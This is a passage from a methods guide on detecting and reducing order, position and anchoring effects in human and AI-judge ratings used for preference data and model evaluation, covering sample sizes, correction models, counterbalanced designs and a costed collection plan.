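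Small imbalances take many votes to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of decided votes needed to distinguish a share of ½ + m from an even split:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4m²)

z₁ depends on the accepted false-positive rate, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real imbalance. At the usual 5% false-positive rate, z₁ is 1.96, and at 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. If one side's true share is 52%, m is 0.02, so n is (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.02²), or 4,900.

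| True share for one side | Order term | Rating points | Decided votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 14 | 4,900 |
| 53% | 0.12 | 21 | 2,200 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 200 |

Ties don't count towards these totals. If a third of votes are ties, a project needs about 7,350 comparisons to get 4,900 decided votes. A null result from a small sample is only weak evidence that there is no effect. With 500 decided votes, the test would miss a true share of 55% about four times in ten.

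### Why repeated votes by one person need clustered errors

The formula assumes that votes are independent. Suppose 100 people vote 49 times each, and each person always clicks the same side, whatever the answers. The 4,900 votes then amount to only 100 independent observations. If 58 of the people happen to click left, the left side wins 58% of the votes.

Position distorted these votes, but they are weak evidence that a new group of raters would also favor the left. Even if the two habits were equally common in general, a group of 100 people would split at least this unevenly about 13% of the time. A test that treats the votes as independent would overstate that evidence, placing the result 11 standard errors from an even split.

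Clustered standard errors deal with this by adding up each person's votes before measuring the uncertainty. In the example, each person's total is 24.5 votes away from an even split of their 49. The clustered standard error is the square root of 100 × 24.5², divided by 4,900, which is 5 percentage points. Treating the votes as independent gives 0.7 points. With the clustered standard error, 58% is only 1.6 standard errors from an even split.

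Real raters are less extreme, but the correction can still matter. *3D Arena* (2025), where people vote on AI-generated 3D objects, collected 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, or about 15 each. Suppose people's underlying rates of clicking left typically differed from the average by 11 percentage points. The correlation between two votes by the same person would then be about 0.05, and at 15 votes per person, it would take about 8,400 votes to match 4,900 independent ones. The real number would be higher because some people vote far more than others, with the 3.7% of users who cast more than 50 votes accounting for at least 12% of the total.

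Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, apply the same idea to leaderboard scores from a site where people compare AI agents that operate computers. They calculate margins of error by treating each judge's votes as a cluster. This requires more judges than scores to estimate, so the site publishes no margins of error when there are too few judges. For example, 211 votes from three people would not be enough for five agents.

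Clustering by prompt is no substitute for clustering by rater. Lee found that allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors in Arena's data, but this doesn't show that one person's votes are independent. Prompts there rarely repeat, and as Kovuru and Jannu point out, clustering by tasks that occur only once reproduces the ordinary standard errors.

If a dataset has no rater IDs, session IDs can partly replace them. When LMArena described what people ask about, it counted only the first vote in each session so that the results would not be dominated by long conversations, the longest of which had 118 votes. People who return for many sessions are still counted once for each.

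### Repeated pairs with the sides swapped

Showing raters the same pair again with the sides swapped can reveal a position effect even if the original sides were not random.

When raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, comparing their scores for the same pair in both orders separates preference from position bias. *AgentLens* (2026) used this method to check AI judges of coding agents. Suppose a judge prefers answer A by 3 points when A is on the left, but by only 1 point when A is on the right. The left-hand answer's lead is then 3 in the first case and −1 in the second. Half the difference between these leads, (3 − (−1))/2 = 2, is the preference for A, and half their sum, (3 + (−1))/2 = 1, is the bias towards the left-hand answer.

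For simple choices, an analyst can count the pairs in which a rater clicked the same side both times. In the Bradley–Terry model with an order term δ, the difference in quality cancels out:

(pairs where the rater chose left twice) / (pairs where the rater chose right twice) = e^(2δ)

If raters chose left twice for 60 pairs and right twice for 40, δ is half the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.20. Pairs in which the rater chose the same output both times don't affect the estimate. The formula assumes that the rater judges the pair afresh the second time.

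An analyst should also report how many verdicts stay the same when the answer order is swapped, because opposite errors can cancel out. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges picked whichever answer came first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second for 4.2%. They kept the same verdict in only 64.8%.

A repeated question shouldn't come too soon after the original. *Video2World* (2026) gave each human rater one unannounced repeat, at least eight questions after the original, and randomized the sides again. That produced only 12 repeats, and the sides would have been swapped in about six of them, which is far too few to measure a position effect.

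### Previous scores and visible verdicts

The next check is a lag regression, which tests whether a score depends on the rater's previous one. Newer models estimate several effects at once. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) combines the influence of previous ratings, the effect of coming first in a batch, and differences between batches in one model. The model relies on random allocation of items, because if good items tended to follow other good ones, the pattern could look like assimilation.

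*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also uses the known scoring order and lets the agreement between two raters change as they work through their items. An analyst could use the model to see whether two raters agree less as a session goes on, which a single agreement figure would not show.

To test for anchoring, an analyst compares raters who saw an earlier verdict with raters who didn't. Let a₀ be the share who agree with that verdict without seeing it, and a₁ the share who agree after seeing it. If seeing the verdict never turns anyone against it, the share of would-be dissenters who went along with it is:

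(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

In Thakur and colleagues' study, agreement with GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72% when assessors could see its label. That 16-point rise is about 36% of the 44% of judgments that disagreed when the label was hidden. Detecting a rise of this size takes only about 140 independent judgments in each group.

The comparison between raters who saw an earlier verdict and those who didn't is fair only if they were assigned at random. Many projects instead send difficult or disputed items to a second rater, who can see the first rater's choice. Agreement on these items might be low because they are hard, which could hide a strong anchoring effect.

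Developers can't rely on a reward model's test results to reveal these problems, because they often test it on labels held back from the same project. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the raters who produced those labels share a bias, a reward model that has learned the bias will look accurate.

### Correcting scores given in sequence

If the side on which each model's output appears varies across comparisons, an analyst can correct for the average position effect by adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model. Scores given one at a time are harder to correct, because early in a session the rater doesn't yet know how good the other items will be. Wang and Pananjady propose a correction method for such scores in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*.

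Workers on Prolific, a platform for online studies, saw circles one at a time. They ranked each circle's size within the whole set by choosing one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%. They could not go back, and they earned a bonus for accurate answers. The experiment with 240 workers and every possible order of five items, where early scores were bunched together, used this task.

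In a second experiment, 50 workers judged ten circles each, and the last five were the same large circles for everyone. Workers who had started with five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10. Those who had started with the same five large circles gave them an average of 6.78 the second time.

A third experiment tested whether the order could make people's scores contradict the true ranking. Fifty workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest in increasing order, and finally the second smallest. Only 10 workers scored the last circle higher than the first, although it was larger. Afterwards, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger, but 16 of them had given it the lower score. When another 50 workers saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, 49 gave the larger of the two the higher score.

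In Wang and Pananjady's model, a score depends on the item's place in the sequence, t, and its rank among the items seen so far, r, where 1 is the worst. The simplest version is:

score = r / (t + 1) + noise

The first item always gets about ½ because the rater has nothing to compare it with. The second gets about ⅓ if it is worse than the first and ⅔ if it is better. This scoring is sensible because, if the items come in random order, r/(t + 1) is the estimate of an item's final standing that minimizes the expected squared error, where r is the item's rank from the bottom among the t items seen so far.

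Suppose a rater scores four chatbot answers in the order A, B, C, D, and there is no noise:

| Answer | True rank (4 is best) | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| D | 2 | 2 of 4 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

Ranking the answers by their raw scores would put D last, although A is worse. Wang and Pananjady's insertion algorithm instead rebuilds the ranking in the order the answers appeared. For each new answer, it finds the rank r that makes r/(t + 1) closest to the score, and inserts the answer at that place in the list:

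1. A starts the list.
2. B's score matches 2/3, so B goes above A.
3. C's score matches 3/4, so C goes to the top.
4. D's score matches 2/5, so D goes second from the bottom, between A and B.

The final order from worst to best is A, D, B, C, which is correct.

A different formula based on the same ranks would not have avoided the problem. Any such formula gives the first answer the same score whether it turns out to be the worst or the best. If it is the worst, its score must be lower than that of a final answer ranked second from the bottom. If it is the best, its score must be higher than that of a final answer ranked third from the bottom. No score can meet both conditions, because a final answer ranked third from the bottom must score higher than one ranked second from the bottom.

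Noise can cause the algorithm to rank items incorrectly. If D had scored 0.52, the nearest match would be 3/5, and D would end up above B. In simulations with 100 items and moderate noise, the algorithm still ranked items more accurately than raw scores did, especially items that came early. However, the simulated scores followed the model exactly.

The algorithm gave mixed results on the workers' scores. Raters usually have some idea what to expect, so Wang and Pananjady added n₀ imaginary earlier items to represent these expectations. The denominator becomes n₀ + t + 1, so a larger n₀ means less correction. In the experiment with every possible order, raw scores ranked the circles well and the algorithm over-corrected, especially when n₀ was small. With ten circles, it did badly when n₀ was 0 but beat raw scores when n₀ was 5 or 10. It also beat raw scores in the third experiment, where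 the researchers had chosen an order likely to cause mistakes. The correction therefore seems most useful for unusual orders, and can make results worse otherwise.

Choosing n₀ is difficult when nobody knows the true ranking. Wang and Pananjady suggest, but don't test, adjusting it until two raters who saw the same sequence produce similar rankings. But those raters may share the same distortion, so comparing raters who saw different sequences would probably be a better test.

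The model also does not account for any influence from the rater's previous score. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking to flag items for a second look, not to replace the raw scores. They expect people who score large amounts of similar work, such as full-time essay graders, to need less correction because they already know the range.

A correction can change a ranking without improving it. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the Compar:IA rankings for formatting, length and language, which moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted rankings measured ability better, so the team recommends publishing both the original and adjusted versions. It makes sense to do the same when correcting for order effects.

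### Giving less weight to suspect comparisons

Another approach keeps every verdict but gives some less weight. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) reduced the weight of workers who were likely to answer many items. On one dataset with two labels per item, this raised the accuracy of majority voting from 76.9% to 80.9%. The method works when the busiest workers are less accurate, as they were in that dataset, but in simulations it made the results worse when they were more accurate. An analyst usually can't tell which case applies without knowing the right answers.

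Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose weighting each comparison by how likely it is to reflect a cognitive bias. Their reward model multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by a number β:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r₁ − r₂))

Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Lowering it for one comparison means that the comparison has less influence on what the reward model learns. Horter and colleagues set it with this formula:

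β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

D is the estimated probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias. β falls to ½ when D equals θ, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β was 0.95 for a comparison with D = 0.3 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.5. These settings come close to keeping some comparisons and deleting the rest.

In that experiment, a language model estimated D by reading the prompt and both answers and judging which answer was more biased. The researchers ran it on each pair in both orders to offset its position bias. They also used 20 labeled examples of each type of bias to find cases where the model tended to get the direction wrong, and reversed its estimates there. D depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common mistake keeps nearly full weight.

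No human raters took part. The researchers used questions designed to provoke errors such as the sunk cost fallacy, and paired a correct answer with a biased one. They then marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons, trained reward models on these labels, and used the reward models to train a language model. The language model's share of correct answers was:

- 42.4% before this training;
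- about 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1;
- 67.6% after training with β adjusted for each comparison.

Other fixed values of β did about as badly as 1, which is unsurprising because changing β equally for every comparison mostly rescales the reward model's scores. On a smaller set of 205 questions, the adjusted version reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β, but its gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

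The benefit depended on how well the judge could spot each bias. For the 21 bias types that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.

Three-quarters of the labels were wrong, so most of the information about which answers were right must have come from the judge. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β. Training a model on the judge's verdicts alone would show how much the simulated human labels added.

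The method would also struggle with order effects, because a judge can recognize the sunk cost fallacy in the text of an answer but can't tell from the text whether an answer won because it was on the left. A developer could instead lower β for very fast votes or for raters who nearly always click the same side, though there seems to be no published test of this. For questions of taste, there is also no correct answer to check the weights against. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic.

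### What no correction can recover

Suppose every rater sees answer A on the left and answer B on the right, and 60% choose A, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4. A could be better by 0.4 with no position effect, or the two answers could be equally good with a position effect of 0.4. Any combination that adds up to 0.4 fits the data equally well. Adding raters who see the same order would make the estimate more precise but would not separate quality from position.

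Borrowing an order term from another project is risky. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used an AI judge in repeats of political science studies, found that the judge leaned towards the second option in one study and had almost no lean in another. Human raters' lean may also vary between tasks.

Comparing three or more models can help a little in telling an order effect from a difference in quality. Suppose model A always appears to the left of B and C, B always appears to the left of C, and the left-hand model wins 60% of the votes in each pairing. If this were due to quality, A would lead B by 0.4 in log-odds and B would lead C by the same amount, so A would lead C by 0.8 and win 69% of those votes. The observed 60% therefore suggests an order effect. But this works only if strengths add up exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Bakshi and colleagues found a departure from this assumption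 in votes between versions of the same model, and an analyst could easily mistake a similar departure for an order effect.

Analysts can sometimes undo partial anchoring. If a rater sees an earlier score x, moves a share λ of the way towards it and gives a score of y, their own score r would have been:

r = (y − λx) / (1 − λ)

If a rater sees an earlier score of 8, moves two-thirds of the way toward it, and gives a 7, they would have given a 5 alone. Estimating this fraction, λ, requires a comparison with raters who didn't see the earlier score. The correction also magnifies small errors, so if the 7 is off by half a point, the estimate of the rater's own score is off by 1.5 points.

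When a rater copies, λ is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so an analyst can't recover the rater's own opinion. An analyst who knows which verdicts each rater saw can discard the copied votes, but if 14 of 15 raters copied the first, only one vote remains. Without a record of what raters saw, the analyst can't tell those 15 votes from 15 independent ones.

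## Which ways of collecting judgments reduce the effects?

Developers do better to deal with order effects before collection starts, because no correction can recover an opinion that a rater never formed. Draws and colleagues adapted a 12-question checklist from business psychology for use at this stage. Its questions include whether the task gives workers any idea of how other people judged an item, and whether workers know at the start how long the work will take.

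### A separate random order for each rater

Suppose 15 raters score the same set of answers, and each score rises by half a point after a good answer and falls by half a point after a bad one. If all 15 see the same order, an answer that follows a good one gets an average that is half a point too high. If the software shuffles the answers separately for each rater, roughly half the raters see that answer after a good one and the rest see it after a bad one. The errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by about 0.13 points (0.5/√15).

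Shuffling the order turns a shared bias into noise, which helps when a project averages several scores. Each rater's score is still off by half a point, so shuffling doesn't help anyone who has to rely on a single score.

Mathur and colleagues recommended giving each crowdsourced rater the items in a separately shuffled order, but did not test this. The case for it is still strong, because shuffling prevents any systematic link between an item and what came before it. Shuffling takes a few lines of code, but raters may agree less often because they no longer share the same distortion, and a developer could mistake this for a drop in quality.

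Flipping a coin for each rater to decide which output appears on which side also reduces the effect of position, but with three raters per comparison, all three see the same arrangement a quarter of the time. Software can prevent this without extra ratings by giving two raters one arrangement and the third rater the other.

### Counterbalancing four systems

Random orders balance out only on average. In a small study, one system could happen to come first too often, or to follow the best system too often. Counterbalancing rules this out. If raters score answers from systems A, B, C and D one at a time, four orders are enough:

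| Rater | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each system appears once in each position and immediately follows every other system exactly once. For example, B follows A for rater 1, D for rater 3 and C for rater 4. Rater 1's order is ABDC, and each later rater's order is the previous one with every letter moved one step along the alphabet and D going back to A.

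A simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) also puts each system in each position once, but B follows A three times and A never follows B. Suppose A's answers are excellent and contrast lowers the next system's score by 0.4 points. Under the rotation, B loses 0.3 points on average while C and D lose nothing. Under the balanced plan, B, C and D each follow A once and lose 0.1 points on average, so comparisons among them stay fair.

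A's lead over the other three still grows by 0.1, because A never follows itself. An analyst can estimate this carryover and adjust for it. Williams developed such plans for experiments that apply several treatments in succession to the same material (*Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, 1949).

A Williams design puts each system right after every other system equally often. It uses as many orders as there are systems if that number is even, and twice as many if it is odd. With three systems, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put B right after A twice but never A right after B, so the design also needs the three reversed orders. Sailer's free R function, *williams {crossdes}*, generates these designs.

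The plan balances only which system's answer comes immediately before another's, and only within a prompt. It doesn't balance the transitions between prompts, where the first answer to one prompt follows the last answer to the previous one. Shuffling the prompts and randomly choosing one of the four orders for each prompt keeps those transitions from forming a pattern.

### Practice items and breaks

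Practice items address the problem that raters starting a session don't yet know how good or bad the answers will get. The items should cover the full range of quality, and the developer should leave their scores out of the results. Draws and colleagues give the example of people judging whether products match a search for "paella pan". If the first products have nothing to do with kitchens, an ordinary saucepan may look relevant. A few real paella pans in a practice set would give people a better standard.

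No experiment seems to have measured how much practice items reduce order effects, so the evidence for them is indirect. Among careful workers who scored translations, the influence of the previous score fell by about two-thirds between the first and last thirds of a 100-item batch. This suggests that experience helps, but that five or six practice items may not be enough. For a rater who judges 60 items, ten practice items would add 17% to the cost.

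There is even less evidence that breaks help. Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in average scores in sessions that typically lasted under an hour, so breaks may be unnecessary in short sessions. A paid five-minute break after each hour of work would raise costs by about 8%.

Breaks can also change ratings, because a rater may return with a different standard, like the annotator who found more passages in research papers annoying on the second day. If a rater judged all of system A's outputs on the first day and all of system B's on the second, this shift would look like a difference in quality. Every session should therefore include all the systems in equal proportions.

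### Required viewing and ties

Some raters stop at the first acceptable answer. Rating software can prevent this by disabling the vote buttons until a rater has scrolled through both answers, or by including a question that nobody can answer without reading both. *First Is Best*, a psychology study of whether people favor the option they see first, showed each option in turn for 30 seconds before asking for a preference, so nobody could skip the second.

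Requiring raters to view both answers takes time, and volunteers who usually vote within seconds might leave. It also can't make people remember both answers equally well. Participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study saw both answers in turn and still favored the second, whereas *LLMAdBench* used an attention check and found an order effect close to zero. Neither study compared raters with and without the requirement, so its benefit is unknown, and developers should also balance how often each answer appears on each side.

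A tie option lets raters who see no difference say so instead of picking a side out of habit, but some will pick a side anyway. In *paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, consumers tasted two identical samples, and a majority reported a preference even though they could answer "no preference". They may have assumed that samples in a test must differ.

Developers can measure position effects with similar pairs, such as two answers from the same model to the same prompt, like those in MultiPref. Identical texts would be too obvious to raters.

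According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), 30–40% of votes in three datasets of public comparisons were ties. If 35% of votes are ties, a project needs about 54% more comparisons to collect the same number of decided votes as it would without ties.

It is also unclear what a tie indicates about the models. The same paper found that ratings predicted results 1–3% better when the calculation ignored ties. Ties were more common on very easy prompts and on prompts with objective answers, so in many ties both models probably got an easy question right. A developer who wants fewer ties could choose harder prompts, without forcing raters to invent a preference.

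### Hiding other people's verdicts

Under full blinding, raters never see one another's verdicts. The best experimental evidence for it comes from finance. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) worked with Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' quarterly earnings and could normally see earlier forecasts. The site hid those forecasts for randomly chosen companies and users. The researchers then matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by another user who could see the earlier forecasts.

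The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate in 62 of 103 cases. If blinding made no difference, a result at least this favorable would occur about 2% of the time. Individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about a fifth of a cent per share. Seeing other forecasts helped each user a little but made their errors more alike, so averaging removed less of the error.

After each user made a blind forecast, the site showed them the other users' forecasts and let them revise their own. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the first forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones ten times and less accurate twice. The margins were small. For Facebook, the first forecasts missed by 2.27 cents per share on average and the revised ones by 2.36.

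Estimize then began hiding other users' forecasts until people had made their own. Over the next year, its average forecast beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiment, though other conditions may have changed too. Users who couldn't see each other's forecasts could always see Wall Street's, so the experiment tested the effect of removing only one of several anchors.

Hiding a colleague's vote takes almost no effort, but removing pre-filled answers can slow the work. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labeling videos took 30% longer without pre-filled answers, averaging 190 seconds instead of 146. The difference in time varies by task. AI marks saved little time for the translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study, and suggestions saved none for the workers who labeled Covid-19 conversations.

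### Committing to a verdict first

In a less strict protocol, raters submit a verdict, then see someone else's and can revise their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. An AI tool flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnosis.

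When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed to a judgment before seeing it. A flag appeared whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. The researchers compared findings just above and below that threshold and found that a flag raised the chance of a radiologist reporting the finding by 24 percentage points when it was visible from the start, and by 11 points when it appeared after the radiologist had committed.

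Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice made the radiologists less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. For findings on which experts usually agree, their accuracy was 66% when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group, and 94% when the AI was right, compared with 96%. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

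These differences are uncertain because the study had only 19 participants. Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which committing to a judgment first slightly improved predictions, one in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and one that detected no difference.

The radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses afterwards. Pathologists revised their answers much more in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. On average, they moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not this improved accuracy. One possible reason they revised more than the radiologists is that they could adjust an estimate slightly, rather than having to keep or reverse a yes-or-no diagnosis.

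Committing first therefore keeps the first verdict independent but may not protect the final one. The software should save the first verdict before it reveals anything and never overwrite it. It should save any revision separately, along with the time and what the rater had seen. An analyst can then calculate how far each rater moved:

share moved = (revised score − first score) / (other person's score − first score)

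Without a record of the first score, the analyst would have to estimate this share from a separate group of raters.

First verdicts are better for training data and for measuring agreement, but revised verdicts may be better when a project needs the best available answer for a particular item. Raters who know they can revise may rush their first attempt, so a developer could show them other raters' verdicts for only a random share of items.

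### When discussion is worth the cost

When a question has a right answer, letting raters discuss it after they have answered independently can improve accuracy a lot. In *Cicero* (2018), online workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. They answered alone and then debated with a partner in a text chat. Their accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points among workers who only read a written argument for the opposing answer. But a discussion took an average of 225 seconds, while reading an argument took 14.

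The workers had written rules to cite, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions. On questions of taste, a rater may give in to a more persuasive partner. Greater agreement is therefore a poor sign of success, as the study of medical reviewers showed. The ICML trial by Stelmakh and colleagues found some evidence that discussions after independent verdicts don't simply follow the first speaker.

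*Judgment Sieve* (2023) paid four people $20 each to discuss ten items in an hour-long session, or $8 per item. It paid other workers $0.30 to $0.50 per annotation, so the price of discussing one item would buy at least 16 independent annotations.

But that project used its discussions to write guidelines for other annotators, so every later label could benefit from the time spent. This is probably the best use of discussion for most preference data. A few raters can discuss some disputed items to find unclear instructions, and new raters can then judge independently under better ones. Discussing individual items makes sense mainly when an answer is checkable and a mistake would have serious consequences, as with a test question that developers will use on many models.

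### Comparisons, scores and rankings

Each format is exposed to different order effects:

| Format | Main exposure | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | Which answer is on which side or comes first | Balanced sides |
| Scoring one answer | The previous score and answer, and the range of quality in the session | Separate random orders and practice items |
| Ranking a list | Each answer's place in the list | Counterbalanced orders |

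Comparisons seem the safest way to decide which system is better, because a change in a rater's standards affects both answers and it is easy to balance which side each system's answers appear on. Scores are more useful when a developer needs to know whether answers are good enough, not just which is better.

The evidence on rankings comes mostly from AI judges, and the results vary widely. Labroo and colleagues asked two models to rank five texts by how funny they were. By chance, the text displayed first would come last 20% of the time, but it came last 39% of the time with a Llama model and 67% with a Qwen model. When the same models ranked texts by persuasiveness, it came last 16% and 37% of the time, respectively. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a model judge ranked five answers 15,000 times, and each position received close to a fifth of the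 top ranks (17.9% to 22.4%).

Comparisons can also make a preference look stronger than it is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and also score each answer separately. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Both models still tended to pick winners, but on average 13.6% of their verdicts went against their majority choice for that pair. The order of the answers varied at random between repeats, so position may have caused some of these reversals.

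### Replacing people with model judges

Using a model judge with a fresh context for each comparison removes sequence effects and herding, because its input contains neither earlier items nor other raters' votes. But its position effects can be larger than those of human raters.

Mittal and colleagues gave 13 automated judges pairs of coding answers in both orders and checked whether the verdicts matched programmers' choices. They reported each judge's accuracy on all pairs, and its accuracy on only those pairs where its verdict stayed the same after the swap. Many of the overall figures are far below the 50% that guessing would achieve, which makes sense only if a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. On that reading, dividing the overall figure by the other gives the share of pairs with a valid verdict that survived the swap:

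| Judge and task | Accuracy on stable verdicts | Accuracy on all pairs | Implied share of stable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code completion | 63% | 54% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, code completion | 68% | 56% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1, code edits | 52% | 29% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat about code | 67% | 28% | 42% |
| Atla Selene 1 Mini, chat about code | 64% | 19% | 30% |

Atla Selene 1 Mini's developers trained it specifically to judge, so specialized training does not guarantee stability. Two reward models in the study gave verdicts that did not depend on order, but they matched programmers' choices only 46–61% of the time, so removing the position effect is not enough to make a judge accurate.

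Position still affects the verdicts of newer models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible position effects among judges choosing between a machine learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Ai and colleagues found that eight model judges gave inconsistent verdicts on an average of 31% of comparisons when the two versions were swapped, and the most stable judge did so on 24%.

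Other tests found less bias. In *PerSo* (2026), which tested models' understanding of persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. But a model can choose each position about equally often and still reverse many individual judgments when the order is swapped.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), when the order was random, people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it more than 60% of the time. Claude's rate corresponds to an order term of at least 0.4 in favor of the second answer.

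Position effects are easier to deal with in a model than in a person, because a model can judge both orders without remembering its first verdict. This doubles the computation. When the two verdicts conflict, a developer could count the pair as a tie or send it to people, because conflicting verdicts are weak evidence of which answer is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the judges' initial verdicts matched the reference answers for 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped, but for only 47–51% of those where it changed.

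When the judge's choice changes with the order, reading both explanations could recover some of the information lost by treating every conflict as a tie. When Opus 4.6 chose the sound research design in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it was evidently not just guessing.

### A plan for four systems and 200 prompts

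Suppose a developer wants to compare four systems on 200 prompts, with three people judging each comparison:

| Step | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems | 4 × 3 / 2 | 6 |
| Comparisons | 6 × 200 prompts | 1,200 |
| Judgments | 1,200 × 3 raters | 3,600 |
| Swapped repeats | 10% of 3,600 | 360 |
| Total | 3,600 + 360 | 3,960 |

Each pair of systems gets 600 judgments. For systems A and B, A appears on the left for two of the three raters on 100 prompts and for one of the three on the other 100, so each system is on the left 300 times. Applying the same rule to every pair puts each system on the left in 900 of its 1,800 judgments.

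With 60 raters, each rater makes 60 original judgments, all on different prompts. These include ten comparisons for each pair of systems, with the sides swapped for five of them. The software shuffles the comparisons separately for each rater, offers a tie and hides all other votes. Before collection starts, four raters could spend an hour discussing ten difficult pairs of outputs from other prompts to find unclear instructions.

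Each rater also repeats six comparisons, one for each pair of systems, with the sides swapped. The work is split into two sessions of 33 judgments. The first contains only original comparisons, and the second contains 27 originals and the six repeats of comparisons from the first session. At 79 seconds per judgment, the average for text in the study by Broukhim and colleagues, each session lasts about 43 minutes.

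The original judgments take 79 hours and the repeats add 7.9. At $20 an hour, the originals cost $1,580 and the repeats $158. The analyst should leave the repeats out of the ranking, or some comparisons would count more than others.

The repeats measure how many individual verdicts stay the same when the outputs swap positions. If 70% do, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more if raters differ widely in consistency. Six repeats are too few to assess any one rater. The 3,600 original judgments give a more precise estimate of the average position effect.

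Some verdicts would change on a second viewing even if the sides weren't swapped. To find out how many, the developer could repeat another 180 comparisons with the sides unchanged, which would take about four more hours.

Ranking would produce the same number of comparisons with less reading. If three raters each ranked all four answers to a prompt, 600 rankings would yield 3,600 comparisons, and raters would read 2,400 answers instead of 7,200. The developer could leave out a different one of the four counterbalanced orders for each quarter of the prompts, so that each order is used 150 times. But comparisons from one ranking aren't independent, so they contain less information than the same number of separate judgments.
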